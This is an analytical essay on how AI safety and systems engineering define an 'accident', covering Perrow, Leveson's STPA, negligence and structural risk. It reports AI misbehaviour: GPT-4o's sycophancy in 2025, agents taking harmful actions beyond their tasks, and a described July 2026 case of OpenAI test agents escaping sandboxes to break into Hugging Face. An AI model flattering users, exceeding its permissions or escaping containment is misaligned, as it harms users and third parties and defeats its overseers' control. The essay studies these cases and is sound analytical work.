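Perrow did not think every technological disaster was a normal accident. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the 1999 edition of his book contrasts normal accidents with the chemical leak at Bhopal, the loss of *Challenger* and the explosion at Chernobyl, which he attributed to serious failures of management. Maas nevertheless lists *Challenger* among the disasters normal accident theory has helped explain.

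Kroll and colleagues go further, arguing that people knew the hazards behind such catastrophes and failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. They call it a misconception that these catastrophes are freak accidents arising from unforeseeable interactions. The record on *Challenger* supports them, but hindsight makes the general claim easier to believe. After a disaster, investigators search through years of memos and usually find a warning. How much that warning should have counted depends partly on how many similar warnings came to nothing.

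A definition that excludes foreseen kinds of event has awkward results. It would exclude Three Mile Island if Perrow is right that systems like that plant eventually fail, and *Challenger* because some engineers knew about the problem with the seals.

### Does the word excuse anyone?

The fullest argument about foresight in AI safety followed Krueger's post of 30 January 2023, *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*. Krueger expects developers to release AI systems recklessly, as he would expect with any unregulated technology that can harm outsiders. He argued that calling the resulting catastrophe an accident would absolve developers who should have known better, some of whom "almost certainly did". He didn't want to call it misuse either, because he thought that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but that most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of destroying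 it for a large personal benefit.

Several AI safety researchers replied that "accident" doesn't excuse anyone. John Wentworth wrote that he associates the word with a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", since that is how industrial accidents usually happen. Rohin Shah noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He thought that Krueger's preferred word, "structural", was more likely to excuse people, because it suggests that the situation was at fault and nobody in particular did wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but he worried that blaming developers would make people think it was enough for developers to be more careful, when competition and other incentives would still push them towards less caution.

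Steven Byrnes said he had read Krueger's key paragraph repeatedly without seeing how an accident absolves anyone. He imagined a driver whose friends dare him to drive for 20 seconds with his eyes closed, and who accidentally goes through the front door of an IKEA. "Accidentally" sounds natural here, although anyone could have foreseen the crash. This is good evidence that an accident need not be unforeseen, because the driver knew what kind of thing might happen and the odds were far worse than 5,000 to 1.

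Another commenter, Olivier Coutu, objected that "accidentally" means only that someone didn't do a thing on purpose, whereas a child who has broken a vase says "it was an accident" in the hope of avoiding blame. Byrnes replied that the parents would probably answer, "Well you should have been more careful!" That answer accepts that the breakage was an accident but still blames the child.

One commenter proposed replacing "accident" with "recklessness". Rob Bensinger replied that researchers who don't feel reckless would conclude that a warning about recklessness was meant for someone else. He thought the real problem with "accident" was that it sounds minor, like breaking a plate.

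So far the dispute is about what a word means, and the evidence is examples and how they sound to the people arguing. After reading the replies, Krueger still thought most people use "accident" more strictly. Byrnes acknowledged that usage might vary between regions or professions. A survey could settle this, but nobody in the exchange had one.

Byrnes also checked whether Krueger had any other objection to the word "accident". He asked Krueger to imagine replacing it everywhere with a phrase for an incident that the people who ran the AGI's code did not specifically intend or desire. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that could do most intellectual work as well as people.) This should have satisfied Krueger if his only complaint was that "accident" implies surprise, but he answered that the phrase still assumes there is such a thing as "the AGI code", which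 rules out many possible risks. He had a similar objection to a chart in which Byrnes showed a single team trying to build AGI without a catastrophe. Krueger thought it implied that the goal was to write a manual for building AGI safely, when people could also agree not to build it at all.

Byrnes and Krueger disagree about the risk. Byrnes was mainly concerned with a team that loses control of its system, and Krueger with the conditions in which many teams take chances they shouldn't. Redefining "accident" wouldn't narrow their disagreement. Whether the harm was foreseen doesn't distinguish the two concerns either, because a team may know that it could lose control, and competing companies may together cause a harm that none of them foresaw.

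They did agree that accident and misuse don't cover every case. Byrnes described a war in which two countries' AGIs each do what their generals want, and everyone on Earth dies in the crossfire. He counted this as neither an accident nor misuse. But he still wanted a word for harms that the designers never wanted, because newcomers tend to assume that an AI could kill everyone only if a villain told it to. "Accident" can be that word without requiring that the harm be a surprise.

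### Negligence and blame

Negligence law separates what happened from whose fault it was. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. An article in the Harvard JOLT Digest calls it the essential legal backstop when an organisation operates an AI system badly or deploys a working one wrongly. Courts generally ask whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have foreseen harm of that general kind. A builder who leaves a trench unlit is negligent even if he doesn't know who will fall into it, and he can't escape liability by proving that he never thought of the danger.

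A definition of "accident" could usefully borrow this reasonable-person test. Suppose two companies sell identical driverless cars. One pays analysts to look for hazards, and they list pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. The other doesn't look. Both companies' cars then hit such pedestrians. If an accident must be something the company didn't actually foresee, only the company that didn't look has had one. Under a reasonable-person test, either both companies have had an accident or neither has.

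An accident need not be unforeseen. In Leveson's definition, the loss is "not necessarily unexpected". If accidents had to be unforeseen, the word would mean roughly "harm that was nobody's fault", and people could not use it until a court or an inquiry had finished. But people in aviation call a crash an accident before they know who was to blame.

In road safety, by contrast, Coutu reported that people are abandoning the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody is to blame. Another commenter noted that some car insurers say "collision", which leaves fault open. The car industry's history gives people a reason to be wary of "accident". Kroll and colleagues recall that before Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965, the industry promoted the view that crashes were isolated incidents. Supporters of that view blamed people, especially reckless drivers, but not the carmakers.

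Dobbe sees a similar shift of responsibility in the International AI Safety Report, which warns that malfunctions can cause serious harm even when users don't intend any. Dobbe asks whose intentions are supposed to matter. Ordinary users often can't recognise a malfunction. But once developers know that a malfunction arises in use, they can foresee it and should be responsible for preventing the harm. A warning framed around users' intentions could leave preventing harm to the people least able to do it.

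Dobbe connects this with the "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher M. C. Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers, even if that person had little control over what the system did. The article in the Harvard JOLT Digest calls a human overseer in this position a "liability sponge" and argues that rules requiring human oversight could turn the ordinary limits of human attention into automatic legal violations. The operator of the Uber test car was only partly in this position. She was watching a television show, but Uber had also left her to do two people's work.

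Dobbe overstates the argument in a heading, which says that foreseeable malfunctioning "should not be framed as cause for 'unintended harms'". A developer can foresee a harm without intending it. Dobbe makes the same mistake here as the social scientists who treated "unintended" and "unanticipated" as synonyms. The argument needs only the weaker claim that people who can foresee a harm have a duty to prevent it. Even that claim applies "once we know" about a malfunction, so it is less useful for the first occurrence.

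Responsibility for an accident need not depend entirely on foresight. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an approach from the legal scholar Lior, whose example is a security robot that injures a child in a shopping mall. Lior asks whether one side exposed the other to a disproportionate risk. The child poses hardly any danger to the robot's owner, while the robot poses considerable danger to the child, so the liability belongs with somebody on the robot's side.

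### What OpenAI knew about GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that led the model to flatter its users. The case is a useful test because the company published an account of what its staff had noticed beforehand. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that desirable qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects". A longer account published within days, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

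The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on whether users gave an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Different people and tests had picked up different things before the launch:

| Source | What it showed before the launch |
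|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal discussions | Staff had talked about the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" |
| The Model Spec | Its rules explicitly discouraged sycophancy |
| Research teams | They were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the launch checks |
| Expert testers | Some said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but sycophancy was not explicitly flagged |
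| Automated tests | The results generally looked good, but no launch test tracked sycophancy |
| A trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new model |

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI had clearly foreseen this kind of event. The description "sycophancy in GPT-4o" is also specific enough to act on, because a team can test for it, and OpenAI began adding such tests after the rollback. But nobody seems to have predicted that this particular update would cause sycophancy, and OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle. The episode therefore meets the condition only if "unanticipated" applies to particular events rather than kinds of event.

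The answer is less certain under a reasonable-person test. OpenAI explains that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, so a sycophantic model was a fairly predictable result of rewarding thumbs-ups. It does not say whether anyone on the team made that connection before the launch. OpenAI also wrote this account after the event, so hindsight may have turned a vague unease about tone into a warning, and the company had an interest in mentioning how good its other results had looked.

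Whether the misbehavior counts as unforeseen depends on the date by which someone had to foresee it. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company knew the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI doesn't report injuries to any particular users, but suppose the model encouraged one person to act on an angry impulse on Friday, and another on Monday while the rollback was under way. OpenAI knew about neither person, but it had recognised the fault by Monday. If an accident can't be of a kind that the people responsible foresaw at the time, and OpenAI's earlier discussions don't count as foresight, then only Friday's harm was an accident. What OpenAI knew on Monday matters a great deal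 for judging whether it acted quickly enough, but the same fault harmed both people, and OpenAI wanted neither result.

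## How does systems engineering define an accident?

System safety is the engineering discipline that prevents losses by finding and controlling hazards across a whole system. American aerospace and defence projects have used it since the 1950s. Leveson's 1995 textbook *Safeware* defines an accident as "an undesired and unplanned (but not necessarily unexpected) event" that causes at least a specified level of loss. Ladkin (1998), who checked the book's definitions for logical faults, notes that they are based on about seven years of research into the engineering literature.

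Of the three conditions under test, this definition requires only harm. A loss can be a death or an injury, but also damaged property, polluted land or wasted money. The definition doesn't depend on what the designers wanted. Not performing an intended function is called a "failure", and Leveson's *Safety III* (2020) notes that failures and accidents may overlap but aren't the same. The words in brackets mean that an accident doesn't have to be a surprise.

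The word "unplanned" excludes some of the events that people want "unanticipated" to exclude. The dust from a demolition is part of the firm's plan, so it isn't an accident. The driverless-car company expects about ten fatal crashes a year but plans none of them, so each one is an accident. In some cases, though, it is unclear whether an event was planned. An engineer who notices a cheap vase and runs the robot anyway isn't trying to break it, but has arguably planned on it breaking.

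Leveson's later wording is shorter and much wider. The slides of Leveson's talk *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* define an accident as "any undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss", including intentional losses. A saboteur plans the harm, so "unplanned" must here mean unplanned by the people responsible for the system. This removes the distinction that Amodei and colleagues wanted to draw between accidents and misuse. The slides also count damage to reputation and a delayed product launch as losses, though few people would call a delayed launch an accident. The 2018 *STPA Handbook*, by Leveson and Thomas, mostly uses "loss" instead of "accident", because some industries speak of accidents and others of mishaps or adverse events. The 1995 wording is more useful than the later one as a definition of "accident".

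### Losses, hazards and constraints

Investigators often explain an accident as a chain of events and look for the one that went wrong. In 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, in Colombia. The pilot had asked to approach by way of a radio beacon named Rozo, and typed "R" into the flight computer. But "R" stood for a beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations of why the pilot typed that letter, including that the crew skipped a check, that the printed chart used "R" for Rozo but the computer didn't, and that the airline hadn't warned its pilots about duplicate names. Each explanation is logically sufficient, and an investigator who wants someone to blame will probably stop at the pilot.

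In Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), safety means keeping a system within limits, and an accident is a sign that something did not keep it there.

The analysis starts with the losses that stakeholders want to avoid and works back to hazards. A hazard leads to a loss only when conditions outside the system are bad enough. In Leveson and Thomas's example, whether a release of radioactive material from a nuclear plant kills anyone may depend on the wind and the distance to the nearest city. Engineers can't control the wind, but they can control the release, so the release is the hazard. A hazard must also be a state that the system can do without. An aircraft in flight could crash, but aircraft have to fly, so being in flight is not a hazard.

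A hazard can be restated as a safety constraint that rules it out. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) illustrates this with the automatic doors of a train. A door opening while the train is moving is a hazard, so the constraint is that doors must stay closed while the train moves. Another constraint allows the doors to open only beside a platform, but passengers must also be able to escape from a fire between stations. Writing down both requirements lets designers see the conflict while they can still address it.

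For the chemical reactor whose computer held the cooling water flow fixed, Leveson's constraint is that water must be flowing into the condenser whenever catalyst starts to flow into the reactor. The software must therefore open the water valve before the catalyst valve. The computer may have literally met this requirement on the day of the accident, since a little water was already flowing. The constraint also needs to state how much water must flow, which shows that a constraint can be as incomplete as any other written specification.

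### Who enforces the constraints

Under STAMP, every constraint needs a controller to enforce it. The controller may be a person, a program or an organisation. It needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how the process works. A simple thermostat's model may have only one or two variables, while air traffic control needs a very large model.

Many accidents happen because the controller's model of the process no longer matches the process. At Three Mile Island, operators sent a command to a valve, and an indicator showed that the valve had responded when it had not, because the indicator registered the electrical signal and not the valve's position. The operators then made decisions based on a wrong model of the plant.

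Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways in which a control action can be hazardous:

- The controller does not give a command that safety requires.
- It gives a command that is unsafe.
- It gives a potentially safe command too early or too late.
- It stops an action too soon or continues it for too long.

Controllers form a hierarchy in which legislatures constrain regulators, regulators constrain companies, and managers constrain the people who build and run the machinery. Constraints go down this hierarchy and reports on how well they are working come back up, sometimes slowly. A new technical standard can take years, so engineers at the bottom may have to act before it reaches them. Leveson draws separate hierarchies for building and operating a system, because a manufacturer has to tell its customers what it assumed about the conditions of use.

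On this account, an accident is a failure, anywhere in the structure, to enforce a safety constraint. On *Challenger*, a seal failed to keep hot gas inside the rocket, but in its launch reviews NASA had also mishandled the engineers' warnings and data on seal damage from earlier flights. An investigator does not have to decide which of these failures was the real cause, because all of them left the gas uncontrolled and each needs a different repair.

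The method gets vaguer when applied at higher levels of the hierarchy. After the loss of a second shuttle, *Columbia*, an analysis of NASA's management described the hazard as "poor engineering and management decision making leading to a loss". The analysis produced some definite requirements, such as keeping technical safety decisions independent of cost and schedule. But "poor" is hardly more precise than "unsafe", a word Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to use in describing hazards because it makes the descriptions circular.

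### A hazard analysis for a dosing system

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies the model before an accident happens. The analyst identifies losses and hazards, draws the control structure, looks for unsafe control actions, and works out how each could occur. The example below is invented, and its pharmacology is simplified.

A hospital uses an AI system to recommend daily doses of a drug that the kidneys remove from the blood. The drug doesn't treat the illness below 10 milligrams per litre and is poisonous above 20. A standard dose adds 10 milligrams per litre. Healthy kidneys remove half of the drug between doses, so the level falls from 20 to 10 each day and the next dose brings it back to 20. The patient receives a double dose on the first day to reach 20. A doctor approves each recommendation, a nurse gives the drug, and a laboratory tests the patient's kidneys.

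- **Loss:** a patient dies or suffers a serious injury.
- **Hazard:** during treatment, the level of the drug in the patient's blood is outside the range of 10 to 20.
- **Constraint:** the level must stay within that range throughout the treatment.

The control action is the software's recommendation. It can be unsafe in all four of Thomas's ways, if the doctor and nurse follow it:

| Type | Unsafe recommendation | Level of the drug |
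|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software recommends nothing when a dose is due | Falls from 10 to 5 by the next day |
| Given | It recommends a standard dose when the kidneys now remove only a quarter of the drug | Rises to 25 |
| Wrong time | It recommends the next standard dose half a day early | Rises to about 24 |
| Wrong duration | It continues the double dose for a second day | Rises to 30 |

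Leveson argues that a program that helps people decide is controlling the process indirectly, that it needs a correct model of that process, and that its errors can lead to accidents. She therefore rejects the defence, which the software's makers might offer, that it only advises and a doctor decides.

If the patient with failing kidneys gets the standard dose of 10, the level falls only from 20 to 15 overnight, and the next dose raises it to 25. With repeated doses, the daily peak approaches the dose divided by the fraction of the drug that the kidneys remove overnight. That is 10 ÷ 0.5, or 20, with healthy kidneys and 10 ÷ 0.25, or 40, with failing ones. Half the standard dose would have kept this patient's peak at 20.

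This could happen without anything breaking. The patient's kidneys weaken on Tuesday, but the new test result is waiting in a queue, so on Wednesday the software uses Monday's. The dose it calculates would have been correct on Monday. The doctor, with forty other recommendations to approve, sees a familiar dose on a screen that doesn't show the date of the test.

Several people and organizations could have enforced the constraint. The developer can make the software withhold a standard recommendation when the latest kidney test is more than a day old. But then the patient may get no dose, the hazard in the table's first row, so the software must also call a doctor to set one. The laboratory has to return results before the next dose is due. The doctor has to compare the dose with the result, and the hospital has to give the doctor enough time to do this and the authority to refuse the dose.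 The hospital also decides which patients are suitable for the software. A regulator can require the developer to state that the software depends on daily tests and to report overdoses.

If the patient is poisoned on Wednesday, that is an accident in Leveson's sense, even though someone had listed this sequence of events in advance. The analysis also gives the hospital a list of places to look. It would be true that the system departed from what its designers wanted, but knowing that wouldn't lead anyone to check the laboratory's queue.

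### What Dobbe takes from Leveson

Raji and Dobbe's 2020 paper named things that the technical vocabulary of AI safety had missed, but hardly set out the theory behind its criticism. Dobbe did that in the 2022 chapter, which takes seven lessons from Leveson and adapts each to AI:

| Leveson's lesson | Dobbe's advice for AI |
|---|---|
| High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | Look for hazards in the whole system |
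| Chains of events do not describe accidents adequately | Set constraints on people and organisations as well as on software |
| Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk | Model the process that the AI system helps to control |
| Operators' errors are a product of their environment | Bring together how designers, operators and affected people understand the system |
| Reliable software is not necessarily safe | Include the software, and the companies it depends on, in the hazard analysis |
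| Systems tend to drift towards higher risk | Use audits, investigations and reporting systems to catch the drift |
| Blame is the enemy of safety | Build a culture in which people can report problems |

In the chapter, Dobbe turns the earlier paper's complaints into questions that an engineer can answer. Dobbe asks which constraints were missing in the Tesla crash near Williston, and suggests that either the car must be able to detect a crossing truck or its software must operate only where failing to detect one can't create a hazard. Dobbe also corrects the paper's misstatements about the two crashes, but still calls the Tesla's vision system "faulty" for missing a truck that Tesla had not designed it to identify.

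The lesson about probabilities also applies to machine learning. Training usually makes a desirable output more likely, which combines many dangerous situations into one number without listing any of them. The dosing software could have an excellent average and still recommend a lethal dose to one patient in 10,000. A constraint is a limit that the software must never exceed. Because models will sometimes fail, as emphasized in the 2020 paper, the safeguards around them have to enforce that limit.

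As one simple safeguard, Dobbe repeats Leveson's advice to let operators act in small steps and see a reversible error before it does harm. A nurse who gave half the Wednesday dose and then measured the blood would find the level at 20 and could withhold the other half.

Safeguards also weaken over time. Before the leak at Bhopal, Union Carbide and its Indian subsidiary had shut off refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut staff, and Leveson notes that a similar leak had occurred a year earlier. No single decision made the plant dangerous. In the hospital, doctors who have found the software right for six months may stop looking at the test results without anyone deciding that they should. Audits and near-miss reports are meant to reveal such changes before patients are harmed.

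Dobbe's main example from government comes from the Netherlands, where the state built statistical profiles under a legal instrument named SyRI to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. A court in The Hague ruled the legislation unlawful in 2020. Later that year, the data protection authority found that officials had used a risk classification system in the childcare benefits scandal, in which the state wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell into debt and had to sell their homes.

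Dobbe discusses the two findings as one case and checks it against the four things a controller needs. The system influenced decisions about families, but it drew on illegitimate inputs, had no model of what a false accusation does to a household, and had no safeguards among its goals. A suitable constraint would have given families a proper way to contest an accusation before it ruined them. Dobbe thinks analysts would "naturally" have identified these hazards if their model had included the human consequences. That is easier to say in hindsight, because analysts using STPA would have found the hazards only if somebody had first included the families in the system under study, and officials who regarded those families as suspects may not have thought to do so.

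### Where does the system end?

The choice of where to draw the system's boundary is often the most important one in the analysis. Dobbe's 2022 chapter gives the example of software that predicts crime. Police who patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily make more arrests there, the arrests become training data, and the software then directs police back to the same neighbourhoods. An engineer who studies only the model might correct a bias in its outputs and leave this loop intact.

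Dobbe's 2025 response to the International AI Safety Report makes the same criticism of that report's glossary. The glossary defines a system as one or more AI models combined with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters, but doesn't include the people who use it. Under this definition, the late blood test and the hurried doctor are not part of the dosing system. An analyst would therefore look for remedies in the model or its filters, and could miss a change of protocol, better staff training, or a ban on using the software for certain patients.

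Dobbe also calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. The argument begins with what Leveson named the curse of flexibility. Software has no physical limit comparable to the strength of steel, so it can grow until nobody understands what it should do or even what it should not do. Dobbe regards large generative models as the epitome of this problem, because nobody can yet explain their internal workings. Other companies then build products on these models, which further separates the programmers from the people who know a hospital or a power station. Asked whether general-purpose AI systems are fundamentally unsafe, Dobbe answers "In some ways, yes", and suggests that many safety-critical services should use simpler models.

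The advice is sensible, but the claim that safety belongs only to a whole system in its surroundings goes further than the argument supports. It implies that a model on its own is neither safe nor unsafe. The same general-purpose model could be dangerous when it sets doses unsupervised and harmless when it drafts letters that a clerk reads. Dobbe has shown only that nobody can certify the model once and treat every later use as safe.

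That leaves a practical difficulty for STPA, which requires knowing where a system will operate. In Leveson's example of an automatic door, one hazard in a building is that the door won't open during a fire, while another, on a train, is that it will open between stations. A company that sells a general-purpose model would have to identify its hazards without knowing where it will be used.

Part of the reply is that whoever installs the door can do the analysis. The hospital knows its patients, and the model's developer can pass on its assumptions, as a manufacturer should. Leveson's example also contains a reply that Dobbe does not use, which is that a door may close on somebody wherever it is installed. Some hazards, such as a model stating invented facts with confidence, are present wherever a component is used, and the developer can analyse them without knowing the final use. So Dobbe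 goes too far in writing that, without a context, we "cannot make any claims on safety".

Neither reply covers someone who opens a chatbot at home and asks it what dose to take. The user has only just chosen this use, and no hospital or engineer has analysed it. Dobbe concedes that the flexibility of AI systems makes good process models hard to build. For those who use general-purpose models anyway, Dobbe recommends methods that study a model in its social and technical context. Dobbe cites *From Silos to Systems* (2024), in which Rismani, Dobbe and Moon propose a process-oriented hazard analysis for AI.

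### Who chooses the losses?

Leveson defines an accident by a list of losses rather than by what the designers wanted, so someone has to choose which losses to include. Ladkin notes that this choice is a matter of stipulation. Leveson and Thomas allow management, regulators or customers to define the losses, and suggest documenting any that the analysis leaves out. The US Department of Defense tells makers of nuclear weapons which four hazards to consider, including an accident that produces a nuclear explosion. For most systems, the developer and its customers decide, according to *Engineering a Safer World*.

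A developer who didn't mind harming strangers could therefore leave them out of the stakeholders. Defining accidents by the designer's intent has the same weakness, since fewer harms count as accidents when the designer is callous. The handbook's examples of stakeholders are users, producers, customers and operators, which don't cover a pedestrian or a wrongly accused family. Its examples of losses are broader, and include damage to things outside the vehicle and the loss of sensitive information. An analysis of the Netflix Prize that started from those losses would at least have considered the subscribers' privacy.

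The list has one clear advantage over intentions, because it is written before the harm and outsiders can read it and object, whereas executives can revise their account of what they wanted after something has gone wrong. In *Safety III*, Leveson doesn't claim that engineering can settle what belongs on the list. How safe is safe enough is "trans-scientific", the physicist Alvin Weinberg's term for questions that can be put in scientific language but that science can't answer. Dobbe admits that system-safety methods always "redraw, solidify and impose power relationships" and wants vulnerable people to take part in the decisions. Like the deliberation that Raji and Dobbe proposed, this doesn't tell participants what to do when they disagree.

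### Hazards that nobody listed

*Engineering a Safer World* says that no tools exist for identifying hazards, so analysts have to rely on their knowledge of the field and their judgement. Leveson thinks identifying hazards is usually not difficult, and that most mistakes happen later in the analysis. That may be true of a long-established technology such as trains, but it is less reassuring for a technology whose uses are new.

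The usual answer is that a list needn't contain every cause. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that a ship's designer can provide lifeboats without predicting everything that might sink the ship. A hospital can also set a maximum dose, or keep an antidote on the ward, and these measures will help whether the fault is a late test or something nobody has imagined. But the designer does have to know that ships sink. Such measures protect against unknown causes of a known loss, but not against a loss that is missing from the list.

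Ladkin found a more formal problem, which can be illustrated with three counters that each read 1, 2 or 3. The first two are the system and the third is its environment. At each step, one counter goes up by one, and every possible move is equally likely. The system starts at 1, 1, and the environment is equally likely to start at any of the three numbers. The loss occurs if the counters ever read 1, 2, 3.

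*Safeware* defines a hazard as a system state from which an accident is inevitable under certain conditions in the environment. The state 1, 2 is a hazard because a loss is inevitable once the environment reaches 3. The state 1, 1 is not a hazard because, even with the environment at 3, the first counter may move instead of the second, which avoids the loss. But from 1, 1 with the environment at 3, a loss follows half the time, without the system ever passing through a hazard. Across all paths, the chance of a loss is 30%, and about four-fifths of that comes directly from 1, 1.

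One could repair the definition of "hazard" by counting bad luck as part of the worst case. The state 1, 1 would then be a hazard, but the system has to start there, so it resembles an aircraft being in flight, which the handbook doesn't count as a hazard. Engineers use judgement to decide which risky states are worth preventing. Ladkin criticises the definitions of "hazard" and "risk". His criticism doesn't affect the definition of "accident", which depends on losses and doesn't refer to hazards. But it does show that a complete list of hazards, in the strict 1995 sense, could still miss most of the ways a system causes harm.

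### Is the definition any use to researchers?

Amodei and colleagues presented five research problems along with their definition. The systems-engineering definition attributes accidents to inadequate control across legislatures, companies and hospitals, so a machine-learning researcher may reasonably wonder what to work on.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers on AI safety, mostly peer-reviewed and published before November 2023, and concludes that the field naturally extends older work on technological and system safety. One cluster of papers, on learning to act under constraints, has obvious roots in control theory. But the largest group deals with noisy data and outliers, and the review compares the research on robustness and accuracy to reliability engineering. In Leveson's terms, much of this work prevents failures. It may also prevent accidents,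 but someone has to show that for a particular system.

STPA can supply the connection, because it works down from the loss to a requirement on each component. For example, it can turn "keep patients alive", which is too general to program from, into "never recommend a standard dose when the kidneys remove only a quarter of the drug", which a programmer can build and test. Such a requirement is hard to guarantee in a system that has learned its behaviour from examples. In 2022, Dobbe wrote that nobody yet had a workable and scalable way to build such constraints into training, which is as technical a research problem as any on the 2016 list.

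## Is it an accident when an AI agent chooses the harmful act?

Software that recommends a wrong dose can harm someone without planning to. An AI agent, here a language model that can operate a computer and work through a long task by itself, may write out a plan that includes a harmful act and then commit the act because it helps with the task. The people who built the agent may not have wanted it to do this.

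### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves out harm that arises from incentives and circumstances. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. Mobilising an army by rail meant following interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide quickly and commit fully. On one reading of the war's origins, which historians still debate, this helped turn a crisis into a war, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

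Zwetsloot and Dafoe identify a structural cause by asking what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. It makes sense to look at the engineer if a more careful one would have prevented the harm, but it makes more sense to look at the incentives if the danger would have stayed much the same.

They read the Uber crash in Tempe this way. In their account, engineers switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The NTSB's report, published later that year, complicates this account because it attributed the decision to switch off Volvo's emergency brake to interference between radars. Uber also delayed emergency braking because it worried about false alarms, and that decision fits the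 structural account better.

More than one of these labels can fit a single event. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, and describes the Uber crash as both an accident and a product of bad incentives. A reader objected that the engineers must have realised they were making the cars less safe. One of the post's authors replied that harm can come from malice, incompetence or incentives, and often comes from all three. Suppose a company rushes out a chatbot because its rival has one, skips a security test, and leaves a gap that a fraudster uses to rob customers. Incentives, carelessness and malice all contributed, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure which contributed most.

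The discussion under the post also includes a finer scale, taken from law, for what a person knew and wanted. The first level is intended harm, and the second is harm that someone accepts as a known side effect. The third is recklessness, or knowing that there is a chance of harm, and the fourth is negligence, or missing a chance of harm that one should have seen. "Accident" covers only harm that nobody could have expected the person to know about. That is much narrower than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's use of the word, which covers any harm from unintended behaviour.

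### Slips, misreadings and plans

All these categories concern what people did. More recently, researchers have also examined what the AI system was doing, using words such as "know" and "choose". These words can refer to a system's behaviour and the reasoning it writes out as it works, without implying that it is conscious.

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical AGI safety distinguishes misalignment from mistakes. Roughly, a system is misaligned if it causes harm knowing that its developers would not want it to, and makes a mistake if it causes harm without knowing this.

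*The AI Risk Spectrum* also separates misalignment from accidents, but in a different way. Its three main categories are misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and it defines misalignment as a system pursuing outcomes that conflict with human values, whatever its developers intended. It lists accidents separately as one of several "risk amplifiers", such as competition and corporate indifference, that make all three kinds of risk more likely and more severe. In this scheme an accident can contribute to a misalignment disaster, so the two are not mutually exclusive.

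*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate computers, defines "unintended behavior" more narrowly than the phrase suggests. The behaviour must be unsafe, deviate from what the user wanted, and arise from harmless instructions without an attacker's interference. It must also show coordinated, goal-directed action towards a harmful outcome.

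In Jones and colleagues' main example, a user wants to set up an account with limited privileges, and the agent weakens the computer's security by changing a login setting for the whole machine. The agent misread the instructions and treated the change as part of the task. By contrast, an agent that means to save a file but clicks "Delete" has made a general mistake. Jones and colleagues exclude such mistakes because they expect more capable agents to make fewer of them.

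To find unintended behaviour, the researchers built a system that slightly rewords ordinary tasks, runs an agent on them, and adjusts the wording again while keeping the request harmless. In tasks involving the operating system, up to 72.5% of the starting points led to harmful behaviour by Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku. This figure does not show how often such failures occur in everyday use, because the system was searching for them.

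Two questions bring out how the definitions differ:

| What the agent does | Did it choose the act? | Did it recognise that people did not want this? |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks "Delete" instead of "Save" | No | No |
| Changes a setting for the whole computer because it has misread the task | Yes | No |
| Breaks into another company's servers after noting that this is outside its task | Yes | Yes |

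The definitions classify the changed setting differently. Jones and colleagues would group it with the break-in because the agent made the change deliberately. Google DeepMind's test would group it with the wrong click because the agent did not know the user would object. Sienicki and Sienicki would call the harm accidental in all three cases, whether or not anything malfunctioned, as long as no person intended it.

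Anyone who uses the narrower definitions has to find out what an agent was trying to do. Jones and colleagues rely on the agent's written reasoning, but acknowledge that it may not reflect how the agent arrived at its action.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well an agent can find and exploit software weaknesses. As OpenAI explained in an August technical report, the agents worked in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI had removed the safeguards it puts on its products to measure the models' full abilities. The model behind most of what followed was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release.

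Some agents got out onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on 41 of its production systems, took credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were involved until 20 July.

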